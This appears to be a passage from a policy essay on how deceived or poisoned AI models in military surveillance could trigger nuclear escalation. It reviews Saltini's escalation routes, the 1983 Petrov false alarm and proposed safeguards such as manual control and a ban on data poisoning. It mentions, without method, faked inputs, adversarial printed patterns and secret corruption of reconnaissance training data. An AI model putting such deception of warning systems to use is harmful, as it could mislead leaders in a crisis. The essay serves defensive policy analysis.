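A deceived model does the most damage when leaders have little time and expect the worst. *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems* (Saltini, 2024) describes three routes to escalation. Compromised surveillance software could feed a false warning into the systems that command nuclear forces. The chance to blind an enemy's software could tempt one side to strike first. Failures could also spread through connected conventional forces until a losing state considered a limited nuclear strike.

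The danger of a false warning depends heavily on the political situation. Suppose an alert is 100 times as likely during preparations for an attack as at other times. It would raise leaders' estimate of the chance of an attack from 0.001 percent to about 0.1 percent in calm times, but from 0.1 percent to about 9 percent in a crisis. Alerts are weaker evidence if an opponent can fake them, but leaders who don't suspect a fake will still give them as much weight as before.

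Saltini's routes to escalation are plausible, but she documents no case in which a deceived model caused it. The nearest precedent is from 1983, when a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight for five American missiles, though neither AI nor an enemy was involved. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to use many more. Saltini also writes that attacking AI takes relatively little expertise, which is truer of faking ship positions than of using printed patterns like those in RAND's field test.

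She proposes that states measure how an attack on each AI system would affect the job it does, keep human oversight and the ability to return to manual control, and leave AI out of critical nuclear command functions. Manual control is only a safeguard if enough people still practise it. Leaving AI out of nuclear command wouldn't be enough by itself, because false information could still arrive from conventional surveillance. Commanders would need to know whether each warning came from a learned model or an independent sensor.

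A pledge not to tamper with each other's warning systems would go further. It has a partial precedent in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with the satellites that each used to verify compliance. A ban on data poisoning would be harder to enforce, since investigators may be unable to tell who corrupted a dataset or when. But it would rule out the part of Conti's proposal most likely to cause a nuclear misunderstanding, the secret corruption of reconnaissance models before a war.
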